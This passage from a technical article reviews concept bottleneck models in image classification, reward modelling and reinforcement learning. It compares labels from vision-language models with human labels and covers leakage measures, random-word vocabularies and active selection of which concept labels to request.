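| Post-hoc CBM (2023) | CLIP | Similarity score | Input to the head |
| LaBo (2023) | CLIP | Similarity score | Input to the head |
| Label-free CBM (2023) | CLIP | Similarity score | Target for a concept predictor |
| VLG-CBM (2024) | Grounding DINO | Yes or no, with a box | Target for a concept predictor |

A similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the image and the phrase in CLIP's shared space. It isn't a probability, and there is no set value above which a concept counts as present. A photograph of a crow might score 0.27 for "black wing" and one of a canary 0.24. The crow correctly scores higher, but a person who reads 0.24 can't tell that the canary has no black wings. *Concepts Worth Having* measured how far such scores are from true frequencies, on a scale where 0 is perfect. LaBo's error was between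 0.77 and 0.89 on four datasets, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for concept bottleneck models trained on human labels.

LaBo and post-hoc CBM feed CLIP's scores straight to the head, so they have to run CLIP for every prediction, though post-hoc CBM can instead use concept activation vectors computed from a few example images of each concept, as TCAV does. Label-free CBM adds a layer to an existing network and trains that layer to match CLIP's scores. It doesn't need CLIP after training, and the existing network can be one already trained on bird images.

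Grounding DINO, the labelling model in VLG-CBM, is an object detector that accepts any phrase. Given "black wing", it draws a box around the region that fits best and gives the box a confidence score. If the score is high enough, VLG-CBM labels the concept as present. The box also shows where the concept is in the image, which a similarity score does not. VLG-CBM can use the box to crop the image to the wing and train on the crop alone, so that the concept predictor relies less on the background.

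The semi-supervised models of Hu and colleagues, described earlier, instead infer missing labels from the minority of examples that people have labelled. The inferred labels can be wrong, but they are based on what the human labellers meant by a word, whereas CLIP's scores reflect how the captions in its training data used it. *Concepts Worth Having* includes a hybrid method that uses CLIP's learned embedding space to extend a few human labels to other examples.

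### Concepts first, names afterwards

A vocabulary written in advance may contain concepts that don't help with the task or that the network can't detect. Some researchers therefore start with what a trained network already represents and look for names later.

Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder. It works like the autoencoder in a GlanceNet, but its input is a list of a network's activations, a, instead of an image. The code h is often longer than the input, but nearly all its entries are zero for any given image. Training minimises

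‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where â is the rebuilt list and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code. The second term makes it costly to use many entries at once. Ideally, each entry then responds to one recognisable thing, such as a striped head.

Discover-then-Name, a method from 2024, trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and uses the autoencoder's features as the concept layer. It names each feature after the phrase closest to it in CLIP's embedding space. The developer can't choose the vocabulary, and the method works only with CLIP.

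De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, extend the idea to any image classifier. They train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations, then show the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate an entry and ten that don't, and have it propose a name. GPT-4.1 then labels up to 1,000 images for that concept, in grids of 25, and the researchers train a new concept predictor on these labels. The loss skips image-concept pairs that have no label.

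The second round of labelling is needed because an entry's name is only a guess about what the entry responds to. If GPT-4.1 names an entry "striped head" but the entry responds to any high-contrast edge, using the entry directly would put a false name in the explanation. Relabelling trains the predictor on images that match the name, or at least that GPT-4.1 labels as matching it.

To compare models fairly, the researchers limited how many concepts a prediction could rely on. They multiplied each concept's value by its weight, ignored the signs, and counted how many of the largest products were needed to reach at least 95% of the total. If the products are 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three make up 90% and the first four 96%, so the count is four. With an average of five concepts per prediction, their model named 73.7% of bird species correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original classifier,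 58.1% for Label-free CBM and 48.1% for the better version of Discover-then-Name.

The names can still mislead. For ordinary moles, GPT-4.1 proposed some terms about skin tone, probably because the images it saw highlighted the skin around the mole. On birds, the concept predictors had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.90. GPT-4.1 had also labelled the test images, so this score shows that its labels are consistent enough to learn but doesn't show whether a birder would agree with them.

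### Machine labels against human labels

Debole and colleagues tested whether machine labels match human ones by giving every method the same vocabulary, taken from datasets that already had concept labels. With the methods' original vocabularies, there would have been no matching set of human labels to check against. For birds, those vocabularies had 370 concepts in Label-free CBM, 723 in VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 in LaBo, compared with 112 in the human-labelled set.

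They used three datasets. The bird dataset has its usual 112 concepts and 200 species. The celebrity face dataset has 39 concepts, and the task is to predict the person's recorded gender. The third, Shapes3D, contains computer-generated scenes of one object in a room. Its 42 concepts cover the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The task is to tell whether the object is a red pill.

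The table shows how well three labelling models agreed with the recorded labels, averaged over concepts. LLaVA is a vision-language model that answers questions in words, and the researchers used a small version of it.

| | Shapes: precision | Shapes: recall | Faces: precision | Faces: recall | Birds: precision | Birds: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
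| Grounding DINO | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

CLIP's results here benefited from human labels. Its scores have no natural threshold, so the researchers used the labels to fit one for each concept, which a developer without any labels could not do.

Every scene in Shapes3D has five of the 42 concepts: one floor colour, one wall colour, one object colour, one size and one shape. A program that picked one of each at random would have an average precision and recall of about 12%, so LLaVA did barely better than chance. Grounding DINO found most of the concepts that were present, but its recall of 0.64 and precision of 0.18 imply that it labelled concepts "present" about three and a half times as often as they were.

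Debole and colleagues suspect that the scenes look too unlike the photographs these models were trained on, since the models can surely recognise red in other images. The vocabulary may also be part of the problem. It distinguishes "azure" from "blue" and "navy blue", and has eight sizes from "miniscule" to "enormous". A person shown a single scene might also struggle to say whether its object was "big" or "slightly big". The program that drew the scenes recorded the correct labels, so no human had to make that judgement.

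### What the labeller knew about the birds

On birds, 97% of Grounding DINO's "present" answers were right, and it found 90% of the concepts. These scores may overstate how well it detects concepts in an image, because the bird labels are class-level and a labeller who knows the species can get them right without looking closely.

The prompt in the 2025 preprint by Debole and colleagues told LLaVA which class the image belonged to before asking whether the image contained the concept. For a bird, the class is the species, so a model trained on text about crows can answer "black wing" without using the image. In the shapes data, the class indicates only whether the object is a red pill, which helps little in identifying the colour of the wall. This difference may account for much of LLaVA's rise in precision from 0.13 to 0.92. CLIP, whose scores don't use the class, did slightly worse on birds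 than on faces.

Debole and colleagues do not describe the Grounding DINO step in enough detail to show whether it had similar help. The original VLG-CBM did use the class. According to De Santis and colleagues, it assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for the concept only in images of those classes. If the bird experiment followed this procedure and assigned concepts by the species descriptions, nearly every "present" answer would have been right automatically, because "black wing" could be marked present only in photographs of species listed as having black wings. The 0.97 is therefore weak evidence that Grounding DINO can label an unfamiliar bird.

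De Santis and colleagues showed how much this procedure matters by replacing the bird concepts with random words. When Grounding DINO looked for each word only in images of its assigned classes, the model identified species almost as accurately as the original classifier, using only one or two words per prediction. A model trained on a label that can be positive only for crows learns to recognise crows, whatever the label is called. When Grounding DINO looked for every word in every image, accuracy dropped substantially for both random words and real concepts.

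Zhao and colleagues' method has the same weakness. It marks a concept as present only if CLIP's similarity score between the image and the concept exceeds 0.20 and the image's class is on the concept's list of classes. Their model was more accurate on all 11 datasets than a linear classifier trained directly on the same CLIP features, and it also outperformed eight other concept bottleneck models. Because the labels already contain information about the class, this accuracy is little evidence that the concepts are right.

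### Good answers from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained complete models on the machine labels. The table gives the F1 score for the task and a measure of leakage, where lower is better.

| | Shapes: task F1 | Shapes: leakage | Faces: task F1 | Faces: leakage | Birds: task F1 | Birds: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
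| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| LLaVA's labels | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

Label-free CBM found the red pills almost as well as the model trained on the true concepts, with an F1 of 0.96. Its concepts were poor, even though a person would expect it to find the pills by recognising red objects and pill-shaped objects. In *Concepts Worth Having*, a later study by several of the same researchers, the same kind of model had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.72 for the shape concepts, compared with 0.99 for a model trained on human labels.

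The published study gives an area of 0.31 for these concepts, as did the preprint. If this were the area under an ROC curve, it would be far worse than guessing, which scores 0.5. The later study reports the same task F1 and the same degree of mixing between concepts for this model, so the studies probably used similar models but different measures. The lower numbers look like areas under a precision–recall curve, where guessing scores only the share of positive cases, about 0.12 for the shapes. The later figures are safer to compare with other work.

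An ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on human concept labels for just 340 images predicted concepts better than all three VLM-CBMs on three of four datasets. Its area under the curve was 0.92 on shapes, against 0.72 for the best VLM-CBM, and 0.81 on faces, against 0.68 for the best. A VLM-CBM did better only on the birds, where VLG-CBM had 0.91 against 0.84, though its labeller may have had help from the species. At 7.64 seconds per answer, labelling 39 concepts in 340 faces takes about 28 hours.

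### Measuring leakage without knowing which concepts are irrelevant

The leakage tests described earlier needed concepts that were known to be useless for the task, and most real tasks have none. Debole and colleagues therefore rank all the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the task label, starting with the weakest. For each number ℓ, they train two linear classifiers to predict the task label. One sees the true values of the first ℓ concepts and the other sees the model's predicted values for them. The gap is

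gap(ℓ) = F1 with predicted values − F1 with true values.

A positive gap means that the predicted values contain information about the answer that the concepts themselves do not. The final measure is

leakage = average of max(gap(ℓ), 0) / (1 − average F1 with true values).

The denominator is the largest possible average gap, so the result lies between 0 and 1. For example, a classifier given one, two and then three concepts might have F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with true values, and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7 with predicted values. The gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.13. The average F1 with true values is 0.6, so leakage is 0.13/(1 − 0.6), or about 0.33.

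The researchers checked the measure on 16 invented concepts. Random values scored 0.02, and noisy copies of the true values scored 0.001. Values that contained the task label plus noise scored between 0.58 and 0.96, depending on the amount of noise. Values that mixed the true concepts with one another scored just under 0.6, because information from the useful concepts had spread into the useless ones.

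A model can have a low leakage score without having learned its concepts well. VLG-CBM scored 0.06 on the shapes, but it could barely do the task, so its concepts had little information to leak. On the birds, the true concept values together almost identify the species, so predicted values can hardly identify it any better. Label-free CBM and LaBo therefore scored 0.01, even though their concepts were much less accurate than those learned from human labels.

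The highest score, 0.99, is for the model trained on LLaVA's answers about faces, where the task is to predict gender. LLaVA's prompt may explain this score. If it named the person's gender before asking about each feature, the gender could have influenced every answer, even those about unrelated features. The concept predictor would then have learned to encode gender in all its concepts.

Human labels did not prevent leakage either. On faces, the model trained on them had a leakage score of 0.41, about the same as LaBo. But its concepts mixed with one another far less than those of the three VLM-CBMs. It scored 0.74, and they scored between 0.21 and 0.29, on a scale where 1 means each learned concept depends on only one true concept.

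### Why random words can work

LaBo's task F1 on the birds was only 0.27 with the 112 human-chosen concepts, whereas its developers had reported an accuracy of 81% with its own vocabulary of at least 2,000 phrases. Debole and colleagues attribute the poor result to the lack of a network trained on birds, but LaBo always takes its concept scores from CLIP. The shorter list is probably a large part of the reason, because a long vocabulary can raise accuracy even when its words are meaningless.

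In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) show that a concept bottleneck model using random strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts reached more than 85% accuracy on 100 classes of everyday images. It did equally well with terms from Roman law.

This can happen when both the concept predictor and the head are linear. If a is the list of numbers with which the underlying network describes an image, the concept values are W₁a and the class scores are

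W₂(W₁a) = (W₂W₁)a = Wa.

The two layers amount to a single linear classifier on the network's features. Suppose a has two numbers and the best direct classifier computes 3a₁ + a₂. Let the meaningless concept "yeoxs" have the value a₁ + a₂ and "jurisprudentes" the value a₁ − a₂. A head that computes

2 × yeoxs + 1 × jurisprudentes = 3a₁ + a₂

gives exactly the same answers as the direct classifier. It would do so with almost any other pair of concepts, with different weights.

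The head can usually recover all the information in the network's features if there are at least as many concepts as features, but some is lost if there are fewer. De Santis and colleagues cite earlier work that matched the original network's accuracy with half as many concepts as features. Tapli and colleagues gave 2,500 random strings to a network that describes each image with 2,048 features.

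A reader sees at once that an explanation using "yeoxs" is empty, but the same arithmetic works with sensible words. If a model's explanation for "crow" is "black wing" with a weight of 2, the model might be just as accurate with another name in place of "black wing", so high task accuracy is not evidence that the names fit. The explanation also doesn't show what would happen if the bird's wings were brown.

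Tapli and colleagues propose giving the concept predictor two layers and setting negative values between them to zero, so that it no longer reduces to one linear step. With this change, using random words lowered accuracy on the 100 classes by about 25 percentage points, whereas it hardly affected accuracy in the linear version. The model still did far better than the 1% expected from guessing, so some information still gets through.

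The extra layer also lowers accuracy when the concepts are relevant. The researchers recovered part of the loss by training the head both to predict the task label and to imitate an ordinary linear classifier. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the ordinary classifier. They caution that the imitation might bring leakage back.

They also offer a way to judge a vocabulary before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest similarity, turn the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, and compute the entropy. The entropy is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of ln 100, or 4.61, if all 100 fit equally well. For the everyday images, relevant concepts scored 3.66 and Roman law 4.50. For the birds, the human-chosen attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49, so the vision-language model hardly distinguished between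 them. Even that small difference may come from the length of the lists, because the top 100 of 112 attributes include some that fit badly, while the top 100 of 2,500 random strings all have similar scores.

Another safeguard is to limit how many concepts can contribute to a prediction. In De Santis and colleagues' bird experiments, real concepts gave better accuracy than random words when three to five concepts explained most of each decision, but random words did about as well when there were ten or more. A developer can run the same check by replacing the vocabulary with random words, relabelling the data, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy falls.

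### Cheaper labels and better labellers

The strongest argument for machine labels is that without them, a concept bottleneck model often wouldn't be built at all. In their survey, Knab and colleagues credit language and vision-language models with making large-scale concept extraction feasible. ImageNet, a standard image dataset, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and nobody is likely to pay people to label each photograph for hundreds of concepts.

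Labeling images with a model is much cheaper than having people do it. De Santis and colleagues paid about 14 cents and waited about two minutes for GPT-4.1 to label roughly 1,000 images for one concept, and paid another two cents for the concept's name. At that rate, their 278 bird concepts cost about $44 and their 2,648 ImageNet concepts about $420. People would need about 590 hours to produce the same number of labels for the bird concepts, at 7.64 seconds per answer. Labeling only selected images also saved computing time, since running Grounding DINO on every image for every concept would have occupied one graphics processor for about 300 days.

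The labelling models are also improving. All the models that Debole and colleagues compared are old by the standards of late 2026. CLIP dates from 2021, and they chose a small version of LLaVA to save computing time, expecting larger models to label better. The precision of 0.13 on shapes is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would do. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes a large vision-language model to describe an image's concepts in text, uses a simpler program to extract them, and reports accurate concept predictions.

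Tapli and colleagues compared CLIP with three more recent vision-language models, SigLIP, SAIL and FLAIR, for labelling concepts. With the strongest image network, task accuracy on the 100 everyday classes ranged from 93.6% to 96.1%. The choice of image network affected accuracy more than the choice of labelling model, as one would expect if the head relied mainly on the image features. These accuracy figures do not show which model labels concepts best.

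Better labels would remove mistakes such as labelling a lime wall where there is none, but they would not stop a model from encoding other information in its concept values, since models trained on human labels do that too. General-purpose models may also improve most slowly on specialised images, where human labels cost most. *Concepts Worth Having* tested the three VLM-CBMs on a dataset whose concepts were seven types of skin lesion. Their areas under the ROC curve were 0.50, 0.56 and 0.57, little or no better than guessing. A concept bottleneck model trained on 340 expert-labelled images reached 0.80.

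A developer who relies on machine labels can have people check a sample. If someone reviews 100 of the "present" answers for a concept and 80 are right, the true precision is probably within about eight percentage points of 80%. At 7.64 seconds per answer, the review takes 13 minutes per concept, or 24 hours for all 112 bird concepts. It would show which concepts the labelling model gets wrong, but people would also have to review "absent" answers to find the cases it missed.

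## Choosing which training labels to ask people for

When people label only part of the data, the simplest way to choose that part is to draw images at random, but this can waste labeling effort. Suppose a bird model already detects black wings reliably but can't tell a hooked beak from a dagger-shaped one. A worker labeling random photographs would still spend as much time on wings as on beaks, even though most of the wing labels would match the model's predictions. Active learning uses the model's current state to choose which labels to request next during training.

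### The loop

Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, describe the standard procedure for class labels. It starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, adapt it to concept bottleneck models by filling the pool with pairs, each made up of one example and one concept. A thousand x-rays with ten concepts give 10,000 such pairs, and each pair is a possible question. The loop then has four steps:

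1. Train the model on the concept labels collected so far.
2. Give every unlabelled pair a score with an acquisition function.
3. Ask an annotator about the pairs with the highest scores.
4. Add the answers to the labelled data, remove those pairs from the pool, and return to step 1.

It ends when the budget runs out or when another stopping rule applies.

### Four ways to score a question

In the simplified knee model, the predicted probabilities were 0.2 for a bone spur, 0.9 for a narrowed joint space and 0.5 for sclerosis, and the head's weights on them were 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Suppose the radiologist has time to answer one question about this x-ray.

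Entropy measures how undecided a probability p is:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69, when p is 0.5. The variance of a yes-or-no concept, p(1 − p), also peaks at 0.5 and always ranks such concepts in the same order. (For concepts with more than two values, the two rankings can differ.)

Unlike these two scores, influence-weighted uncertainty includes how the head uses the concept, for example by multiplying the size of the concept's weight by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)).

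| | Bone spur | Narrowing | Sclerosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy | 0.50 | 0.33 | **0.69** |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.09 | **0.25** |
| Weight × standard deviation | **1.2** | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Sclerosis ranks highest by entropy and variance, while the spur ranks highest by the influence-weighted score. The model's prediction for sclerosis is less certain, but a label for it can change the score for severe arthritis by only half a point in either direction. Finding a spur would raise that score by 2.4 points.

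A developer who wants every concept predicted correctly should ask about sclerosis, and one who mainly wants the right grade should ask about the spur. The weighted score also relies on the head, which may have learned poor weights from the first few labels. If the head wrongly gives a concept a weight near zero, people will rarely be asked to label that concept.

Laguna and colleagues use a variant that adds the two parts instead of multiplying them. They set a concept to a fixed high or low value, measure how much the model's output changes, and add a tenth of the concept's variance.

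Expected information gain compares the predictions of several models, called an ensemble, that all fit the labels collected so far:

gain = H(average of the models' p) − average of the models' H(p).

Take two knees for which the ensemble's average probability of sclerosis is 0.5. For the first knee, every model gives 0.5, perhaps because the x-ray is blurred. Both terms are 0.69 and the gain is zero. For the other knee, half the models give 0.05 and half give 0.95. The average is still 0.5, but each model's own entropy is only 0.20, so the gain is 0.49. A label for the second knee shows which models are wrong, while a label for the blurred one would teach them little. Plain entropy treats the two knees as equally good questions, and on the bird task it would send workers many photographs of hidden bellies. (Laguna and colleagues print the formula with its two terms reversed, which would make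 every gain zero or negative.)

### One concept or the whole image

A person takes about 3.6 minutes to answer all 28 attribute questions about a bird photograph, at the rate Wah and colleagues measured. If a model already predicts 25 of the answers reliably, asking only the other three questions takes 23 seconds.

An acquisition function that scores whole images can't identify these savings. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) makes this objection to earlier methods, which score an example by its final answer and so don't show which intermediate step a label would correct. Its method arranges concepts in a graph, scores each one separately, gives more weight to central concepts, and retrains only the concept predictors responsible for most of the loss. A language model supplies the labels.

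Asking for one concept label per image loses its advantage when each image takes a long time to open and understand. Suppose a radiologist needs a minute to do this for an x-ray, plus 7.64 seconds to label each concept. Labelling ten concepts in one x-ray takes 136 seconds, but labelling one concept in each of ten x-rays takes 676 seconds. Each label from the ten x-rays would have to be about five times as useful to justify the extra time.

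### Spreading expert labels to similar images

VH-CBM, the hybrid method in *Concepts Worth Having* (May 2026), selects which labels to ask experts for and applies each answer to more than one image. A frozen network such as CLIP maps every image to a point in its embedding space. Experts label concepts in a few images, and a Gaussian process spreads those labels to nearby points.

A Gaussian process predicts a value for a new point from its similarity to labelled points. For two images with embeddings z and z′, the similarity is

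K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²),

where training sets the scale α and the length ρ. At a distance of ρ, the similarity is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is about 1%. An image close to several labelled black wings gets a high value for "black wing" and a low variance. An image far from every labelled one gets a default value and a high variance, which marks it as a good question. There is a process for every value of a concept, and the method links the values that exclude each other, so evidence for a red belly counts against a blue one. A linear head then learns the task from the resulting concept scores, using the task labels of all the training images.

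In VH-CBM, the experts' labels alone determine what "black wing" means, and the embedding space determines how far each label's influence extends to other images. Because the method never compares an image with a phrase, it also works with DINOv3, a network trained on images without captions.

The researchers began with 40 random, fully labelled images and added five rounds of 60, for a total of 340. The appendix shows that these numbers count whole images' worth of labels, although the main text describes the total as 340 annotated concepts. The celebrity faces have 39 concepts, so a round of 60 means 2,340 labels and the total is 13,260. For the birds, which have 112 concepts, the total is 38,080. All of these labels came from the datasets' existing records, and no expert answered questions during the experiment.

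The table shows the concept F1, averaged over the "present" and "absent" answers for each concept, so these scores are not comparable with the bird F1 of 0.92 that Koh and colleagues reported. In each pair of numbers, the first is the result with CLIP and the second is the result with DINOv3.

| | Ordinary CBM, 340 images | VH-CBM, active choice | VH-CBM, random choice | Ordinary CBM, all labels |
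|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.77 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.89 | 0.86 |

With the same amount of labelling, VH-CBM predicted concepts better than an ordinary concept bottleneck model on all four datasets. On the bird dataset, the DINOv3 version had a higher F1 than a model trained on every label, but it ranked the concepts less well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 compared with 0.97.

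The bird labels also suit this method unusually well. A random draw of 340 training photographs includes more than 160 of the 200 species. The labels are class-level, meaning all photographs of a species share the same values, so if the network places birds of one species close together, a single labelled photograph supplies the right values for nearly all its neighbours. Face labels are not shared in this way, and the gain on faces was smaller.

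The results on skin lesions are the strongest argument for human labels. The three VLM-CBMs did little better than guessing there, but VH-CBM reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.88 with CLIP and 0.92 with DINOv3. CLIP's embeddings therefore contained useful information about the lesions, but comparing them with the names of the lesions did not extract it.

Part of VH-CBM's advantage comes from using a large pretrained network, so a fairer comparison is with a linear probe trained on the same embeddings and labels. VH-CBM had a higher concept F1 than the probe in six of the eight combinations of dataset and network. In the other two, faces and skin lesions with DINOv3, the probe did as well or better. VH-CBM's probabilities were much closer to true frequencies than those of ordinary concept bottleneck models, with errors of 0.02 to 0.04.

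The main comparison was uneven because only VH-CBM chose its labels actively. This made little difference, since the version that chose labels at random had the same average concept F1, 0.77. Active choice scored higher in four of the eight combinations, lower in three and the same in one. It scored higher in all four tests with CLIP and in none with DINOv3, but this pattern may be chance, because each setting had only three runs and the differences were at most four points.

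The selection procedure may have skipped too few pairs to show a benefit. In each round it drew 95 random images and requested labels for the most uncertain pairs among them. On the faces, it kept 2,340 of 3,705 pairs (63%), so it could skip only the least uncertain 37%. It also spread the same number of labels over as many as 515 images instead of 340, which would make labeling slower if opening an image takes time.

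### Naming the qualities of a good answer

Laguna and colleagues apply active learning to reward models, which score a language model's answers and guide its further training. An ordinary reward model gives an answer a single number and no reason for it. Theirs first scores ten named qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward for answer y to prompt x is a weighted sum,

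r(x, y) = w₁(x)c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)c₁₀(x, y).

The weights depend on the prompt, so correctness can count for more for a physics question than for a request for a poem. The model predicts that people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

In this setting, a concept label records which of two answers is better in one respect, such as readability. This comparison is easier than scoring readability out of ten, but each pair of answers needs ten such labels. The dataset, UltraFeedback, has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, so labelling everything would be very expensive.

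The experiment compared choosing at random with choosing by variance, by the influence-based score and by expected information gain. The settings list 320 acquired samples, probably per round, since the store of recent training data holds 32,000. Over five repetitions, expected information gain improved concept accuracy fastest, and the influence-based score came second. Choosing by variance made no significant difference. Laguna and colleagues show these gains as curves, without giving numbers.

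The poor result for variance fits the example of the two knees. The model's variance for "more readable" may be high because two answers are about equally readable, in which case a label for that pair wouldn't help the model judge other answers.

Better concept labels made the reward model's explanations more accurate, but no selection method improved its predictions of which answer is preferred.

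GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied all the concept labels, and the researchers computed the preferences as a weighted sum of those labels. Real preferences may depend on qualities other than the labelled concepts, and different people's labels for a concept like "coherence" vary more than repeated labels from one language model.

The benefit of extra concept labels also depended on the text network. The main experiment used Llama 2, which was released before the dataset. With Llama 3, which had probably seen the dataset in training, extra labels brought little or no improvement under any selection method, because its embeddings already predicted the concepts well.

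### When behaviour changes which labels are needed

The pool of images in the earlier examples stays the same throughout training. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and its actions determine what it sees. An agent that has never opened a door has no images of the room behind it, so labels collected at that stage can't cover the concepts it will need there.

*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) introduced a training method for this case. The agent's network is a concept bottleneck model that predicts concepts, such as the position of a key, from the screen and uses them to choose actions. Earlier methods needed a concept label for every state the agent passed through, which meant labelling between 1 and 15 million states in these games.

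LICORICE divides the labelling budget into rounds. In each round the current agent plays, and the method keeps only a random 2% to 10% of the states, because consecutive screens are almost identical. It collects four to ten times as many states as it can afford to label. Five concept predictors, trained separately on the labels so far, then predict the concepts in each state, and the method requests labels where they disagree most:

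disagreement = 1 − share of the predictors that give the most common answer.

If three predictors output "door open" and two output "door closed", the disagreement is 0.4. For continuous values such as speed, the method uses the variance of the five predictions. After retraining the concept predictor, the method freezes it and trains the agent's choice of actions, which leads the agent to new states for the next round.

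The table gives the reward as a share of what an agent with perfect concepts achieves, averaged over five runs. "No active choice" is the same method, except that it labels states without ranking them. "Random requests" is a simpler method that requests labels at random moments during training.

| | Labelled states | LICORICE | No active choice | Random requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
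| DoorKey | 300 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Pong | 5,000 | 1.00 | not reported | 0.94 |

Each budget is a number of states, and each state is labelled with all its concepts. DoorKey has 12 concepts, so its 300 labelled states contain 3,600 values. The earlier method used far more labelled states on that game, four million.

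Active choice accounts for only part of the improvement. In PixelCartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, using one round instead of four reduced the reward to 0.53, a much bigger loss than dropping active choice caused. The gain from active choice is clearest in DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door. Active choice also lowered the share of wrong concepts there from 16% to 5%.

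The 0.58 for DynamicObstacles is weaker evidence than it appears, because its standard deviation over the five runs was 0.53, so some runs must have failed almost completely while others succeeded. Random requests reached 0.98, but the concept error was close to zero with and without active choice, so something other than the choice of labels probably caused the failures.

Requesting labels at the wrong time can cancel the benefit of choosing them well. Another baseline used the same disagreement score but requested all its labels at the start of training, when the five predictors could disagree only about states that an untrained agent had reached. In DoorKey it reached a reward of 0.76, less than the 0.89 from random requests.

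The labels in these tests came from the games' own code or memory, so they were exact or nearly exact. When GPT-4o supplied the labels, the reward was 0.83 in DoorKey and 0.88 in DynamicObstacles, but below 0.25 in the other three games. GPT-4o got about 30% of the concept values wrong in DoorKey and 82% wrong in Boxing, where it had to give positions to within five pixels. Newer models may do better, but choosing carefully which labels to ask for does not help much if most of the labels are wrong.

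### Confident mistakes

If a model gives a wrong concept value a high probability, its uncertainty is low, and active learning doesn't request the label that would correct it. Suppose the knee model gives an obvious bone spur a probability of 0.01. The standard deviation is then about 0.1, and the influence-weighted score is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The spur ranks below both narrowing and sclerosis, so its label is the least likely to be requested, even though missing the spur is the most damaging mistake on the x-ray.

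VH-CBM has a similar weakness. If a brown-winged female lies close to many labelled black-winged males in the embedding space, the Gaussian process gives "black wing" a high value and a low variance for her too.

Reasoning shortcuts, in which a model gets the task right using the wrong concepts, produce this kind of mistake. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) studied them in models whose head follows fixed rules. One task was to add two handwritten digits, but the training data contained only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A model can read every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3, and still get the last two sums right, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6.

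Three kinds of model got at least 90% of such sums right while identifying fewer than half of the digits. Their confidence in the digits was far too high, with a calibration error of about 0.70. The calibration error for the sums was only 0.01 or 0.02, so checking calibration on the sums alone did not reveal that the digit concepts were wrong.

The proposed remedy, called bears, trains an ensemble whose members must agree on the answers but differ on the concepts. It adds members one at a time. Each new member maximises

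log-probability of the right answer + γ₁ × KL(its concepts ‖ ensemble's average) + γ₂ × H(its concepts).

The first term rewards correct answers. The second uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence to reward concept predictions that differ from the ensemble's average, and the third rewards uncertainty about the concepts. The settings γ₁ and γ₂ weight the last two terms.

In the driving example, one ensemble member may label both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another labels both "pedestrian". Both are confident, and both stop the car when they should. Averaging their predictions gives a pedestrian a 50% probability of each label, the highest possible entropy for two options. Both members have to recognise green lights correctly to get the task right, so their average stays confident there. The members disagree on concepts whose meaning the task leaves open, and those are the concepts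 that need human labels.

On the digits, bears reduced the calibration error for concepts from about 0.70 to between 0.36 and 0.38. An ordinary ensemble, whose members don't have to differ in their concepts, reduced it only to between 0.64 and 0.69. On real driving scenes, bears reduced the error from 0.84 to 0.58, so its concept predictions were still badly overconfident.

The researchers then used this uncertainty to request labels on a puzzle about coloured shapes. Each figure contained three objects, and the model had to judge whether the last figure continued a pattern. It started with labels for ten red squares, which were enough for it to solve the puzzles by a shortcut, such as deducing each object's shape from its colour. In each round, the researchers requested the shape and colour of the ten objects with the highest entropy.

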